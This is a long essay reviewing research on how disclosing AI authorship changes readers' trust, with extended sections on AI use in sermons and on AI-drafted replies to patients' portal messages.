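The texts in a Japanese experiment, *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), are closer to what clergy and doctors write than grading and advertising are. The experiment used 18 short texts, including an apology, a thank-you letter, a letter to a friend in hospital, a campaign speech, a diary entry, a news report and an encyclopedia entry. Each of the 261 participants read four texts and rated the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, as well as how much they would like to deal with the author again. They then saw a notice giving the share of the text that AI had generated or edited, from 0% to 100%, with those sentences highlighted, and answered the same questions again.

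AI had written all of the texts, and the researchers chose the highlighted sentences at random. So the differences between readers who saw different shares of the text highlighted came from what they believed about the text, not the text itself.

Ratings fell further as AI's share of the text grew. Writers of personal letters lost about two more points of trust than writers of factual descriptions, on a scale from −18 to +18, and about three more points for caring. They lost less for competence. Readers who described themselves as knowledgeable about AI were more forgiving, though the kind of text mattered more than the kind of reader. About 39% of the reactions were neutral or positive, mostly where AI's share was under half and the text wasn't personal.

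The readers' explanations show how much a label can affect the way people see a text. In 132 of 929 comments, readers complained about mechanical or unnatural style, and some said the text felt colder now that they knew AI had been used, though the wording had not changed. One participant who believed AI accounted for just 10% of an apology letter still doubted its sincerity.

This experiment probably overstates the penalty for disclosing AI use in a note at the top of a letter. Readers had already formed an impression of the author when a researcher, not the author, corrected it, which is closer to exposure than to disclosure. Readers could also take being asked the same questions again straight after the notice as a hint that their answers should change.

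### Does it help to say what the person did?

If readers respond to the share of AI in a text, a signer who used it lightly should gain by saying so. Some evidence supports this. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people's average trust in a commenter was 3.69 when the comment's source label named a human, 3.39 for a human with AI, 3.06 for AI with a human, and 2.93 for AI alone. Liu and colleagues' earlier study of emails also found that trust fell as the stated role of AI grew.

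But a longer disclosure can preserve less trust than a short one. For *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues gave short news articles to 40 people on and around a research campus. Some articles carried one line saying, for instance, that an AI tool had largely generated the article. Others carried a paragraph that listed the stages at which the newsroom used AI, said that a human had reviewed the result, and gave an address for reporting errors.

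Readers trusted articles with a one-line AI label about as much as articles with no disclosure. With a full, paragraph-long explanation, trust in lifestyle articles fell from about 9.9 to 9.2 out of 15, while trust in political articles didn't change. Half of the readers would have subscribed to the outlet when it disclosed nothing, compared with 28% when it gave the full explanation. Yet 22 of the 34 people in the final analysis said they preferred the full explanation.

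The study is small, and everybody read the unlabelled articles first, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Readers asked for detail but then trusted the outlet less when it supplied it, perhaps because the paragraph-long disclosure kept them thinking about AI for longer. The researchers also had to drop six of the original 40 participants, who hadn't noticed or read at least one of the labels although the instructions told them to. A one-line label may reduce trust only slightly, partly because readers give it little attention.

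### Suspicion without a label

Not disclosing AI use protects trust in the signer only while readers assume that a person wrote the text. In the experiment by Zhu and Molnar that Lee cites, recipients of personal messages mostly assumed this. Elsewhere the assumption looks weaker. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* gave their lowest trust rating, 2.83, to comments with no source label. That rating is too close to the 2.93 for comments labeled as written by AI alone to distinguish the two, but it is far below the rating for comments with a human label.

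Suspicion of AI use can also hurt people who wrote every word themselves. In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues showed participants profiles of Airbnb hosts. According to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), participants who believed that AI had written all the profiles trusted the hosts about as much as those who believed that humans had written them all. Participants who believed the profiles were a mixture had less trust in the hosts whose profiles they thought AI had written, which researchers call the Replicant Effect. Humans had actually written all the profiles, according to *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026).

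Most professional writing is now mixed in this way. Chatbots write some sermons and some doctors' messages, and the recipient can't tell which. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) uses the same term for any loss of trust that results from suspicion alone, and lists examples from online chats, dating profiles and email.

Some readers voice such suspicions in book reviews, without a researcher prompting them. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 reviews of one to three stars for Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% alleged that AI had written the book. The share was 35% for books about generative AI, based on only 37 reviews, and under 6% in every other category. Some of these reviewers had evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for writing they found shallow, which an honest author can't easily rebut. Dibia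 sampled the most visible critical reviews, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary readers suspect that AI wrote a book.

One experiment suggests that disclosure can raise trust by settling whether AI wrote a text. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people trained in machine learning to judge summaries of research papers. The papers' own authors wrote some of the summaries. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, edited others and wrote the rest from scratch. Half of the participants knew which kind they were reading. The others had to guess, and did no better than chance. The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to +2.

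| Kind of summary | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the paper's authors | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by the authors, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that openness itself raises trust, even in text written entirely by AI. But trust in the AI-written summaries barely changed, so their figures support this conclusion only for the other two kinds of text. Disclosure seems to have helped mostly when a person had a large part in the writing, by ruling out something worse that readers might have suspected.

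The readers' comments show why. Those who had to guess the source looked for odd phrases and suspiciously smooth sentences, and one wondered whether a human-written summary came from a non-native English speaker or a chatbot. Readers who knew the source asked whether the summary gave any results. Someone who writes her own letters therefore benefits when her colleagues disclose their AI use, because a missing label reassures readers only if people who use AI reliably add one.

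### Where the penalty disappears

The largest null result comes from programmers. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code. They randomly varied the accompanying note, which stated whether the author had used AI and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how competent the author seemed or how good the code looked. Reviewers rated identical code lower when they thought a junior engineer had written it, so the note could influence their judgment.

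Almost all of these engineers (97.8%) generate code with AI themselves, which probably explains the result. In an earlier study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, but nearly all of that penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves.

Two things weaken the Microsoft result. The researchers did not check whether each participant had noticed the disclosure, so some may have imposed no penalty only because they missed it. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. Still, the sample was large enough to detect a penalty of the size that Gai and colleagues reported, and the results ruled one out.

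There are other exceptions. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* gives its finding in its title. Li and Yang put an AI label on both false AI-written stories and genuine human writing, and found no significant effect on how accurate or credible people thought them. A short review in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that the effect in advertising has been positive in some studies and negative in others.

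The penalty may not vanish once everybody uses AI. Schilke and Reimann found it even among people who used AI frequently, and EGADE reports that people fault others for AI use that they practise themselves. The Japanese readers who knew most about AI still minded it in personal letters. The evidence from Microsoft engineers suggests that the penalty could vanish for code, where reviewers can inspect the work and mainly care whether it runs. It will probably fade for routine text and persist, or at least last longer, where readers want the writer's own attention. Nobody has yet followed the same people long enough to find out.

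### Trust in the text, the person and the profession

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from measuring different things under the name of trust.

Several studies measure whether readers find the text accurate, fair or clear. Disclosure has its weakest and least consistent effect on these judgments. Li and Yang found no effect, and in the research summaries, the readers who knew about AI editing were the most positive. News is a partial exception, because people in some experiments rate headlines as less accurate when they are labeled as AI-generated, even if the headlines are true.

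Schilke and Reimann measure trust in the person, asking, for example, whether participants would give this person a task that mattered to them without being able to monitor it. This is much closer to what a patient does when she follows a doctor's advice, and the penalty for disclosing AI use is clearest here. In a single 2024 study, Rae found that labelling a text as AI-assisted did not change readers' trust in its quality but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. Patients could therefore find a doctor's AI-drafted messages reliable and still trust her less.

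All the experiments here measure reactions within minutes or an hour, so they don't show how disclosure affects trust in a profession over years. The ideal test would assign some dioceses or hospitals to disclose for a decade and others to stay silent, but nobody could run it. Polls like Gallup's can't isolate the effect of disclosure, because too many other things affect their results.

Short-term results don't settle whether disclosure preserves trust in the long term, since the incentives differ. A minister who keeps quiet about AI keeps the trust she would have lost by telling. If a newspaper later exposes her, other ministers lose some trust too, as their congregations start to wonder about their sermons. Every individual can then have a good reason to stay silent even though the profession would do better with openness. This is an argument from the Replicant Effect, not a finding, and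 it could turn out wrong if exposure remains rare or people stop caring.

### From strangers to a known pastor or doctor

Schilke and Reimann say that their experiments capture "swift trust", the kind people form when they first meet somebody they know nothing about. A participant who reads about a fictitious managing director has only two or three facts to go on, so a disclosure of AI use weighs heavily. A parishioner may weigh the same disclosure against twenty years of hospital visits and funerals. Two people in the news experiment similarly said they cared less about what an outlet disclosed than about which outlet it was.

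But a close relationship also raises expectations. The Japanese readers were harshest about letters between friends, where it matters who chose the words. So familiarity may protect a pastor who uses AI for the parish newsletter but hurt one who uses it for a letter to a widow. This is a guess, but it fits the evidence better than assuming that the penalty for strangers stays the same or disappears when people know each other.

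A few studies come somewhat closer to real professional relationships. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants dealt with a human academic adviser whom an AI system sometimes visibly corrected. The adviser's mistakes lowered participants' trust in the adviser, but the visible presence of AI made no significant difference to that trust. However, the AI was checking the adviser's work, not writing in the adviser's name. A survey of patients at Duke University asked about doctors' messages, and an experiment at a Kyoto temple had a robot preach, but neither followed a patient's or worshipper's relationship with a particular person they knew.

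### Is disclosure owed whatever it does to trust?

There is a good argument that preserving trust is the wrong aim. Suppose a patient relies on a letter partly because she believes that her doctor wrote it. If he doesn't tell her he used AI, he keeps trust that she would withdraw if she knew. She bears the risk of relying on him, so she should be able to decide how much to do so, even if his trust ratings fall. Similarly, Wyeth should have disclosed its part in those hormone articles even though doctors would have trusted them less, because doctors ought to have trusted them less.

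On this view, the aim is trust that matches what the person or text deserves, which researchers call calibrated trust. The disclosure penalty is then a reason to disclose. The experiments show that many people would rely on a text differently if they knew AI was involved, so silence misleads those who assume it wasn't. A Microsoft engineer who says nothing about using AI probably misleads nobody, since almost all of his colleagues use it and don't think less of each other for it. A minister who says nothing when writing to a bereaved family is more likely to mislead them, since they may assume the letter was written without AI.

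A true label can also mislead. Altay and Gilardi, who studied headlines, concluded that readers took "AI-generated" to mean that no human had supervised the work. One reader in the Japanese experiment, who believed that AI had produced 70% of a text, complained of "barely any effort to proofread what the AI wrote", although the notice had not mentioned proofreading. If a doctor spends ten minutes correcting a draft and then adds "written with AI", her patient may conclude that nobody checked it and ignore sound advice. The patient would then have a less accurate belief than if the doctor had added nothing, and could be harmed as a result.

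This is a serious objection to bare labels but a weaker one to disclosure, because the doctor can write that AI drafted the message and that she checked and changed it. However, such wording did not remove the penalty when Schilke and Reimann tried it, and the news readers reacted worse to the longer label that mentioned human review. Readers may have believed the reassurance and still trusted less, which was their decision to make, since they weren't mistaken about the facts. Or they may not have believed it, in which case even careful wording left them with a false picture. These two explanations have very different implications for a rule on labels, and none of these experiments shows which is correct.

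Another objection is that disclosure can be unfair, because if only honest people disclose, only they are penalized. Schilke and Reimann warn that compulsory disclosure without strong enforcement would have this result. Institutions therefore have reason to be careful about how they write and enforce their rules, but the objection doesn't show that a patient or parishioner has less of a claim to know.

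Readers disagree about when AI use should be disclosed. Akpinar and colleagues grouped their participants by attitude and found that 39% strongly favoured disclosure in research writing, while 35% were enthusiastic about AI and tended to oppose a universal duty to disclose. One of the enthusiasts thought that disclosing help "behind the scenes" could become a distraction. That seems right for light editing, but leaving each signer to decide where light editing ends is riskier. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a survey of 777 researchers, whose reasons for not disclosing AI use included their own judgement that it was appropriate and the feeling that everyone now does it. People also tend to fault others for AI use that they allow themselves, so a signer who asks only whether she would mind is likely to misjudge whether her readers would.

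## What should congregations be told about AI in sermons?

Preachers have always borrowed sermons, so they were guessing what their listeners would mind long before chatbots existed. Whether the borrowing misled anyone depended mostly on what the congregation already knew.

### Borrowed sermons

Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, defended preaching other people's words in the last book of *On Christian Teaching*, which he finished around 426. He thought men who spoke well but couldn't compose anything worth saying did nothing wrong if they memorised somebody else's wise and eloquent text and delivered it to the people. A nineteenth-century English translation adds the condition "without deception", though the Latin is vaguer, something like "if that is the part they are playing". A verse in Jeremiah condemns prophets who steal God's words from one another, but Augustine answered that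 God's word belongs to anyone who obeys it, so the real thief is the preacher who speaks well and lives badly. On this view, how a preacher lives matters much more than who composed his words.

The Church of England went further and made borrowing compulsory. Many parish clergy in Tudor England had little education, and the government did not trust all of them to preach the new Protestant doctrine. It issued a Book of Homilies in 1547 and a second under Elizabeth I, and clergy without a licence to preach had to read these sermons aloud. Hardly anyone in church can have mistaken them for the vicar's own work, since the Crown had publicly ordered the readings. In Turkey today, the state's Directorate of Religious Affairs similarly issues a Friday sermon that imams across the country read out.

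Sellers of sermons have been less open. In 1769 John Trusler, an English clergyman, offered his colleagues about 150 sermons at a shilling each, printed in type that imitated handwriting. This saved them from copying the sermons out, and a parishioner who glimpsed the pages would have assumed the preacher had written them. Websites such as SermonCentral now supply sermons for preachers to adapt, and congregations usually don't know where the text came from.

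A dispute among Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, shows how listeners can react when they learn that a preacher used someone else's material without credit. In June 2021 the denomination elected Ed Litton, an Alabama pastor, as its president. Within weeks, people posted videos that set passages from his sermons beside nearly identical ones by his predecessor, J.D. Greear. Litton said he had used the material with permission, and Greear confirmed it. Litton still apologised for not giving credit, and his church took more than a hundred of his sermons off its website.

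Greear's permission settled what Litton owed him, but not what Litton owed his own listeners. No author loses credit when a pastor preaches a chatbot's draft, so if anyone has a complaint, it is the congregation.

### How many preachers use AI?

Preachers who don't disclose that they used AI in a sermon mislead fewer people if the congregation already expects it, so it matters how common the practice is. Survey estimates seem to differ widely.

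Studying Congregations' *Where AI Meets the Holy Spirit* (2026) reports on a survey that asked more than 7,400 leaders of American congregations how often their congregation used generative AI. About two in three of those who answered said "not at all". In Lifeway Research's *Pastors' Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a phone survey of Protestant pastors from a random sample of churches, 42% said they were using AI for ministry. In Barna's *New Research*, by contrast, only 13% of Protestant pastors said they didn't use AI at all. ChurchTechToday's *The 2026 State of AI in the Church* (2026) opens with the claim that "the debate is over".

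| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Studying Congregations, autumn 2025 | about 6,000 congregational leaders | about a third of congregations use generative AI |
| Lifeway Research, September 2025 | 1,003 senior pastors, by phone | 10% use AI regularly for ministry, 32% are experimenting |
| Barna, December 2025 | 442 pastors, online | 87% use AI for something, 24% to write or edit sermons |
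| ChurchTechToday, 2026 | 509 church leaders | 64% of preachers have used AI in sermon preparation |

Much of the gap comes from who answered. ChurchTechToday ran its survey with an online community for pastors who want to learn about AI, and pastors who dislike AI are unlikely to spend much time there. Only 2.4% of its respondents said they were avoiding AI. In Lifeway's random sample, 18% were intentionally avoiding it and another 20% were ignoring it.

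The surveys also count different things. Barna and Pushpay, a company that sells software to churches, asked leaders about both themselves and their churches. About 60% of leaders used AI for personal purposes at least several times a month, Christianity Daily reported, but only 33% said their church was using it, almost exactly the share that the big survey of congregations found. A pastor who drafts on his own laptop may honestly report that his congregation doesn't use AI.

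Larger congregations are also more likely to use AI. Of congregations with 50 or fewer people at weekend worship, 79% reported no use of generative AI, compared with 24% of those with more than 250. Because the survey counts every congregation equally and the larger ones have far more people, the share of worshippers whose congregation uses AI must be higher than a third.

The oddest disagreement is between Lifeway and Barna, which both tried to survey a cross-section of Protestant pastors, three months apart. Lifeway counted 56% as non-users and Barna 13%. AI use can't have grown that fast. Lifeway asked pastors to choose one description of their AI use for ministry, while Barna reported use task by task, including graphic design and scheduling. A pastor who once made a poster with AI could tell Lifeway that he was waiting to see better examples and still count as a user for Barna. Scott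 McConnell, Lifeway Research's executive director, said in Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026) that some pastors may be using AI without knowing it. Barna's online survey probably also missed some pastors who avoid computers. Lifeway's figure better shows how many pastors think of themselves as users.

None of these figures measures how many sermons AI wrote. "Sermon preparation" can mean asking a chatbot for the background to a psalm, and 36% of the pastors Barna surveyed used AI for biblical or theological research. According to the title of Fuller's interview with Christian Miller, a quarter of pastors let AI write their sermons, a claim that seems to come from Barna's 24%. But that figure covers "writing or editing", so it includes pastors who asked for help shortening their own drafts. Barna compares it with the 12% who were comfortable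 using AI to write sermons in 2024, but concedes that the two questions measure different things. Unless many pastors hide what they do, the share who preach sermons mostly composed by AI is well below a quarter.

The congregations that use AI most are also the most likely to set theological limits on it. Several of their leaders told researchers that they used AI for newsletters, minutes or translation but not for sermons. Leaders of congregations that don't use AI rarely gave theological reasons for abstaining, and mentioned environmental and ethical concerns far more often.

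### What churchgoers accept

Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,200 Americans who attend a Protestant church at least monthly. Of these, 44% agreed that there was nothing wrong with their own pastor getting help from AI when preparing sermons, and 43% disagreed. More people disagreed strongly (24%) than agreed strongly (16%). Men were more accepting than women (53% against 37%), and people who attended at least four times a month were slightly less accepting than those who came less often.

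Barna found more enthusiasm. Mbah's *Many churches lack AI policies despite widespread support among pastors, study finds* reports that 58% of practising Christians had positive views of AI writing sermons, compared with 27% of pastors. This is hard to reconcile with Lifeway's result, since writing a sermon goes further than helping to prepare one. Perhaps people are more relaxed about AI in general than about their own pastor using it, or Barna's panel simply liked technology more. Still, Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reported that 72% of practising Christians worried about AI replacing spiritual leaders.

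Neither survey asked whether pastors should tell people they used AI. But 43% of churchgoers object even to AI help with preparation, so many of them would presumably want to know if AI drafted the whole sermon. Pastors seem to sense this, as 62% in Lifeway's survey selected nondisclosure by people who use AI for ministry as a concern.

### Robots in the pulpit

*Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a direct test in real places of worship. The first of its three studies took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto. A robot called Mindar, which looks like the Buddhist deity of mercy, delivers a 25-minute sermon there on the Heart Sutra, and a human priest preaches in the building next door.

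The researchers surveyed 422 visitors as they left one building or the other, and excluded 24 who had come specifically to see the robot, Mindar. They gave each person 1,000 yen (about eight dollars) and let them donate any part of it to the temple. After the human's sermon, 80% donated, compared with 68% after the robot's. Visitors also rated the human as more credible, giving him 3.51 on a five-point scale and Mindar 3.12. The credibility questions covered whether the preacher was a good religious role model and believed the sermon's message.

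The visitors had chosen which building to enter, and 39% of those who saw Mindar believed in a god, compared with 62% of the others. The two groups also heard different sermons. The gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for belief and earlier giving, but such adjustments can't rule out every other difference.

Their experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore was better controlled. They randomly assigned a robot or a human preacher to each day, and both delivered the same text from the *Tao Te Ching*. The 239 visitors rated the robot more than a point lower than the human for credibility on the same five-point scale. Those who heard the robot also rated the temple 0.8 points lower and, by the researchers' statistical model, gave at least a quarter less money.

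Finally, the researchers had 274 Christians read the same sermon online, telling some that a preacher had written it and others that an AI program had. A member of the research team had written it. Readers told that it was by AI rated the author's credibility 4.40 out of ten, compared with 7.55 among those told that it was by a preacher. They also expected to feel less committed to their faith if they heard the sermon at their own church (5.41 against 6.41).

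Everyone in these studies knew that a machine was preaching or had written the text. No one heard a human preacher deliver a chatbot's draft, or learned afterwards that a preacher had done so. The studies therefore show what happens when a machine openly replaces the preacher, but not whether a minister should disclose that AI helped her.

Jackson and colleagues' explanation suggests that a minister who uses a chatbot would lose less credibility than a robot preacher. People learn beliefs most readily from someone who takes risks or makes sacrifices they would avoid if they didn't hold the belief, such as a person who eats the mushroom he calls safe. A robot gives up nothing for its religion, but the minister has still given up evenings, a better salary and, in some traditions, marriage. However, the visitors in Singapore rated both the temple and the robot as less credible, and the drop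 in donations was more closely tied to the temple's credibility than to the preacher's. Members might therefore hold a preacher's use of AI against the whole church.

### Is the labour part of the office?

Pope Leo XIV's warning to the priests of Rome against AI homilies was advice, not a ruling, since he gave it while answering questions in a private session (Mancini, *Pope tells priests to use their brains, not AI, to write homilies*, 2026). He compared the brain to a muscle, but said the most important point was that a true homily shares the preacher's faith. *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome* (2026), the published text, quotes him as saying that AI "will never be able to share the faith". He said parishioners want to see their own priest's experience of having known and loved Christ.

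The pope didn't mention disclosure. His argument implies that it wouldn't help much, because a priest who tells the congregation that ChatGPT wrote the homily is being honest but still isn't sharing his faith.

Brad East, a theologian at Abilene Christian University in Texas, thinks the work of preparing a sermon matters in itself. "To me, the drudgery is part of the point," he said in Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025). He doesn't want pastors preaching from scripture they haven't studied, and he thinks the church could wait two generations to see what AI does to people before using it.

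Defenders of AI reply that a pastor who spends less time on research can spend more with someone who is dying. Paul Hoffman, a pastor in Rhode Island, answers that sermons are also part of a pastor's relationship with the congregation, and asks whether AI knows about the miscarriage or the divorce in the third row. The pastor does know and can add what the draft lacks, but a fluent draft makes it harder to notice that something is missing.

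Naomi Sease Carriker, a Lutheran pastor in North Carolina, has felt the pull of both sides. In a busy week she gave ChatGPT the Bible reading and some blog posts she admired, and within thirty seconds she had a 900-word sermon. She thought it was really good, and she also thought it felt wrong, so she didn't preach it. She still uses AI to start a draft or to write a conclusion, and asks why the Holy Spirit couldn't work through it. That is a fair question for anyone who accepts that the Spirit can work through a commentary or a tired preacher. It doesn't settle what to tell the congregation, though. Listeners could believe that the Spirit was at work in a sermon and still want to know who wrote it. (Her blog posts raise the same issue, since the chatbot's sermon would have borrowed from the bloggers too.)

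Rabbi Daniel Bogard, who teaches other rabbis to use AI, compares arguing with a chatbot to chavrutah, the Jewish practice of studying the Talmud with a partner. He says that chavrutah at its best is less about understanding the text than about understanding your partner and yourself. By that standard, a chatbot can do only part of what a study partner does. According to Pirkei Avot, a collection of rabbinic ethics, whoever repeats something in the name of the person who said it brings redemption to the world. A rabbi who already names the commentators she quotes could easily extend that practice to the chatbot.

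Miller's rule allows help with form but requires the substance to be the speaker's own, which is hard to reconcile with borrowed sermons. Fuller, himself a theologian, challenged him with the examples of Moses, the biblical letters that others may have written in Paul's name, and reprinted sermons by John Wesley, the founder of Methodism. A pastor who tells her congregation that she is reading one of Wesley's sermons because she can't improve on it deceives nobody, even though every idea is borrowed. Most traditions also expect preachers to draw on ideas that are not their own.

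Miller seems to be asking preachers to tell the congregation where a sermon came from and to own its substance. Telling the congregation is a matter of honesty, and it is enough to clear the Wesley reader and Augustine's reciter of dishonesty. Owning the substance is mostly a matter of preaching well, but with personal stories it is also a matter of honesty. If a chatbot invents a touching encounter and the preacher tells it as something from his own ministry, he has lied, even if a note in the bulletin says he used AI.

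### What churches have written down

Denominations have mostly issued general advice. The Southern Baptist Convention calls for "the utmost care and discernment", and the Vatican urges careful use for the common good, but neither specifies what a pastor should tell a congregation. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose sermons mostly come from ordinary members, comes closest by allowing AI content with attribution. In its 2024 principles for its own use of AI, the church promises attribution where people might otherwise mistake who wrote something. That condition is sensible because it doesn't require speakers to disclose minor help such as spell-checking.

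Individual churches have written down even less. In Barna's survey, 94% of pastors thought churches should have some guidance on AI, but 79% said their own church had none, 17% had informal guidelines, and 4% had an official policy. Even in ChurchTechToday's group, which was much keener on AI, only 9% had a formal policy, and 46% had not told their congregation about AI use in any form. Some of that 46% may use AI only for posters or minutes, so the figure doesn't measure undisclosed AI sermons.

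Without a policy, each preacher decides alone what to disclose. Carey Nieuwhof, an author who trains church leaders, offers a rule of thumb: "if you are uncomfortable disclosing how you use AI, you are overusing it." The rule works well as a private warning but badly as a standard, because a preacher with no qualms would pass however much AI she used, while a nervous one might fail for using a grammar checker. Nieuwhof's advice that pastors write the first draft themselves is easier to apply.

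### What a preacher could say

If AI composed a substantial part of a sermon's wording, the preacher should tell the congregation, because most listeners will assume she wrote it herself. One sentence is enough, such as "I worked out this sermon's argument myself, and ChatGPT wrote much of the first draft." If AI only found commentaries or corrected grammar, few listeners would rely on the sermon any differently if they knew, so a short standing note on the church's website is enough.

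A preacher who uses AI to write a sermon should tell the congregation aloud. A line in the printed bulletin won't reach people who watch online, and many of those in the building won't read it. People will probably trust her less, as happened to most of those who disclosed AI use in experiments outside churches. If she isn't willing to accept that for a funeral sermon, she should write it herself.

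A church council could also ask members what they want to know before anyone has used AI without disclosing it. Lifeway found an even split, so a preacher can't safely guess what members want, and most congregations that don't use AI have never discussed it.

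## What should patients be told about AI in doctors' messages?

In medicine, the decision to disclose AI use often belongs to the hospital as well as to the doctor who signs the message. Many American doctors find an AI draft reply waiting when they open a patient's message, because their hospital has switched the feature on, whereas a preacher who wants an AI draft of a sermon has to ask a chatbot for one. The hospital can also have the software label replies that start from a draft.

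### How a draft becomes a doctor's message

Epic, which makes electronic health records, runs the MyChart portal, where patients can send questions to their clinic's inbox. Epic's software passes a patient's question and parts of the patient's record to a large language model, which drafts a reply. The doctor sees the draft with the question. She can edit and approve it, as UC San Diego's *Introducing Dr. Chatbot* describes, or ignore it and write her own, and either way the reply goes out under her name.

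At UC San Diego Health, the tool drafted replies only to messages about refills, test results, paperwork and general questions (Tai-Seale 2025, *Automated Response Technology Integrated into EMR and Patient-Physician Communication*). A newer Epic feature drafts plain-language notes explaining blood test and scan results. Memorial Hermann (2026), a hospital group in Houston, reports that clinicians have used it for over 55,000 messages, and that patients sent 32% fewer follow-up questions when the clinician started from a draft. Clinicians decide when to use the draft, so part of that difference may reflect which results they used it for.

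Hospitals want the help because patients write far more than they used to. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports that the average patient sent about one message a year in 2020 and 2.5 in 2025, while office visits also rose. In 2024, according to The New York Times' *That message from your doctor?* (2024), about 15,000 doctors and assistants at more than 150 health systems were using MyChart's drafting tool. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 19% of doctors reported using AI to draft portal replies, up from 9% in 2024. (The AMA is the American Medical Association, the country's largest organisation of doctors.)

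Those figures don't show how much of the AI's wording reaches patients. In a Stanford pilot summarised in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average. The 35 studies in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* suggest that nearly all drafts needed editing. But staff at a telemedicine service, whose messages may well have been more routine, sent 16,006 of 22,157 suggested messages unchanged and modified only 815, according to *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation of a human-in-the-loop telemedicine communication support system*.

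AI drafts are also getting better. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate replies to 51 cancer patients' messages without knowing which system had produced them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of five for quality, while drafts from two systems built on other models averaged 4.27 and 4.39. As drafts improve, doctors will probably edit them less, so more replies will count as AI authorship rather than AI assistance.

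In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026, cited in *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026), 46% of American adults didn't know whether a healthcare provider had ever used AI in their care. Another 37% thought that none had, and 16% said that one had.

### The Duke survey

The most detailed evidence on how patients react comes from Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. In late 2023 they invited all 2,511 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, nearly all of them current or former Duke patients, to take a survey, and 1,455 (58%) responded.

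Each participant received three imaginary exchanges with a "Dr. T", one a week, in random order. In the least serious, a patient asks the doctor to resend a prescription for the diabetes drug metformin. In another, an antibiotic is making the patient nauseous. In the most serious, a lung scan has shown a mass that is probably a hamartoma, a growth that is usually harmless, and the patient asks whether to worry.

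The researchers had two replies to each question. Doctors wrote one as they normally would. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, wrote the other, and two doctors checked it and made minimal changes. The researchers also varied the stated author, independently of the real one. Some participants saw a label stating that Dr. T had used text generation software and had checked the message for accuracy, others saw one stating that Dr. T had created the message entirely without such software, and the rest saw no label. The three topics, two real authors and three label conditions made 18 versions.

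The researchers varied the true author and the stated author independently, so some people read ChatGPT's text under a label crediting Dr. T alone, and others read a doctor's text under the AI label. This let them separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the label. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that they were satisfied, that the information was useful, and that they felt cared for. The table shows the average differences that Cavalier and colleagues report.

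| Comparison | Satisfied | Useful | Cared for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's text instead of the doctors' text | +0.30 | +0.28 | +0.43 |
| AI label instead of no label | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| AI label instead of human label | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.19 |
| Human label instead of no label | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.04 |

Patients liked ChatGPT's replies better than doctors', and an AI label lowered their satisfaction by about a third as much as ChatGPT's wording raised it. The two effects didn't appear to interact, so a patient who reads ChatGPT's reply under an AI label should be about 0.2 points more satisfied than one who reads the doctor's own reply with no label. Most people were satisfied in every condition: 85% with ChatGPT's text and 76% with the doctors', or 78% with the AI label and 81% with none.

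People preferred the AI's replies partly because the doctors wrote so little. The doctors' whole answer about the metformin was "Sure, will send it over now." ChatGPT apologised, promised to resend the prescription, advised checking with the pharmacy and praised the patient's diligence. Many people apparently see length and courtesy as signs of care. But a doctor who had sent the short reply at once would have served the patient just as well.

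The disclosure penalty here was much smaller than the one Schilke and Reimann measured, probably in part because participants rated a message, not the person who sent it. The penalty here was largest for feeling cared for, which fits the Japanese experiment in which using AI hurt the writers of personal letters most. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a November 2026 commentary on a later review of AI in health communication, points out that none of the studies reviewed measured trust directly.

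The bottom row of the table, which matters most for honesty, shows that ratings without a label were about the same as ratings with a label crediting Dr. T with every word. The small differences could easily be chance. Cavalier and colleagues infer that patients may assume a human author unless told otherwise, though they didn't ask participants what they assumed. If they are right, a hospital that sends AI drafts without a label benefits from a belief it knows is often false.

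One of the researchers, Anand Chowdhury, said in Healio's *'Reassuring' findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages* (2025) that disclosure "won't alienate patients". That is probably true of people like these respondents, who were volunteers with a median age of 57. Most of those whose education was recorded were college graduates. It is less certain for a patient who learns that a doctor she has seen for years sent her a message written by AI. Few people had much experience with chatbots in 2023, and Chowdhury expects attitudes to change.

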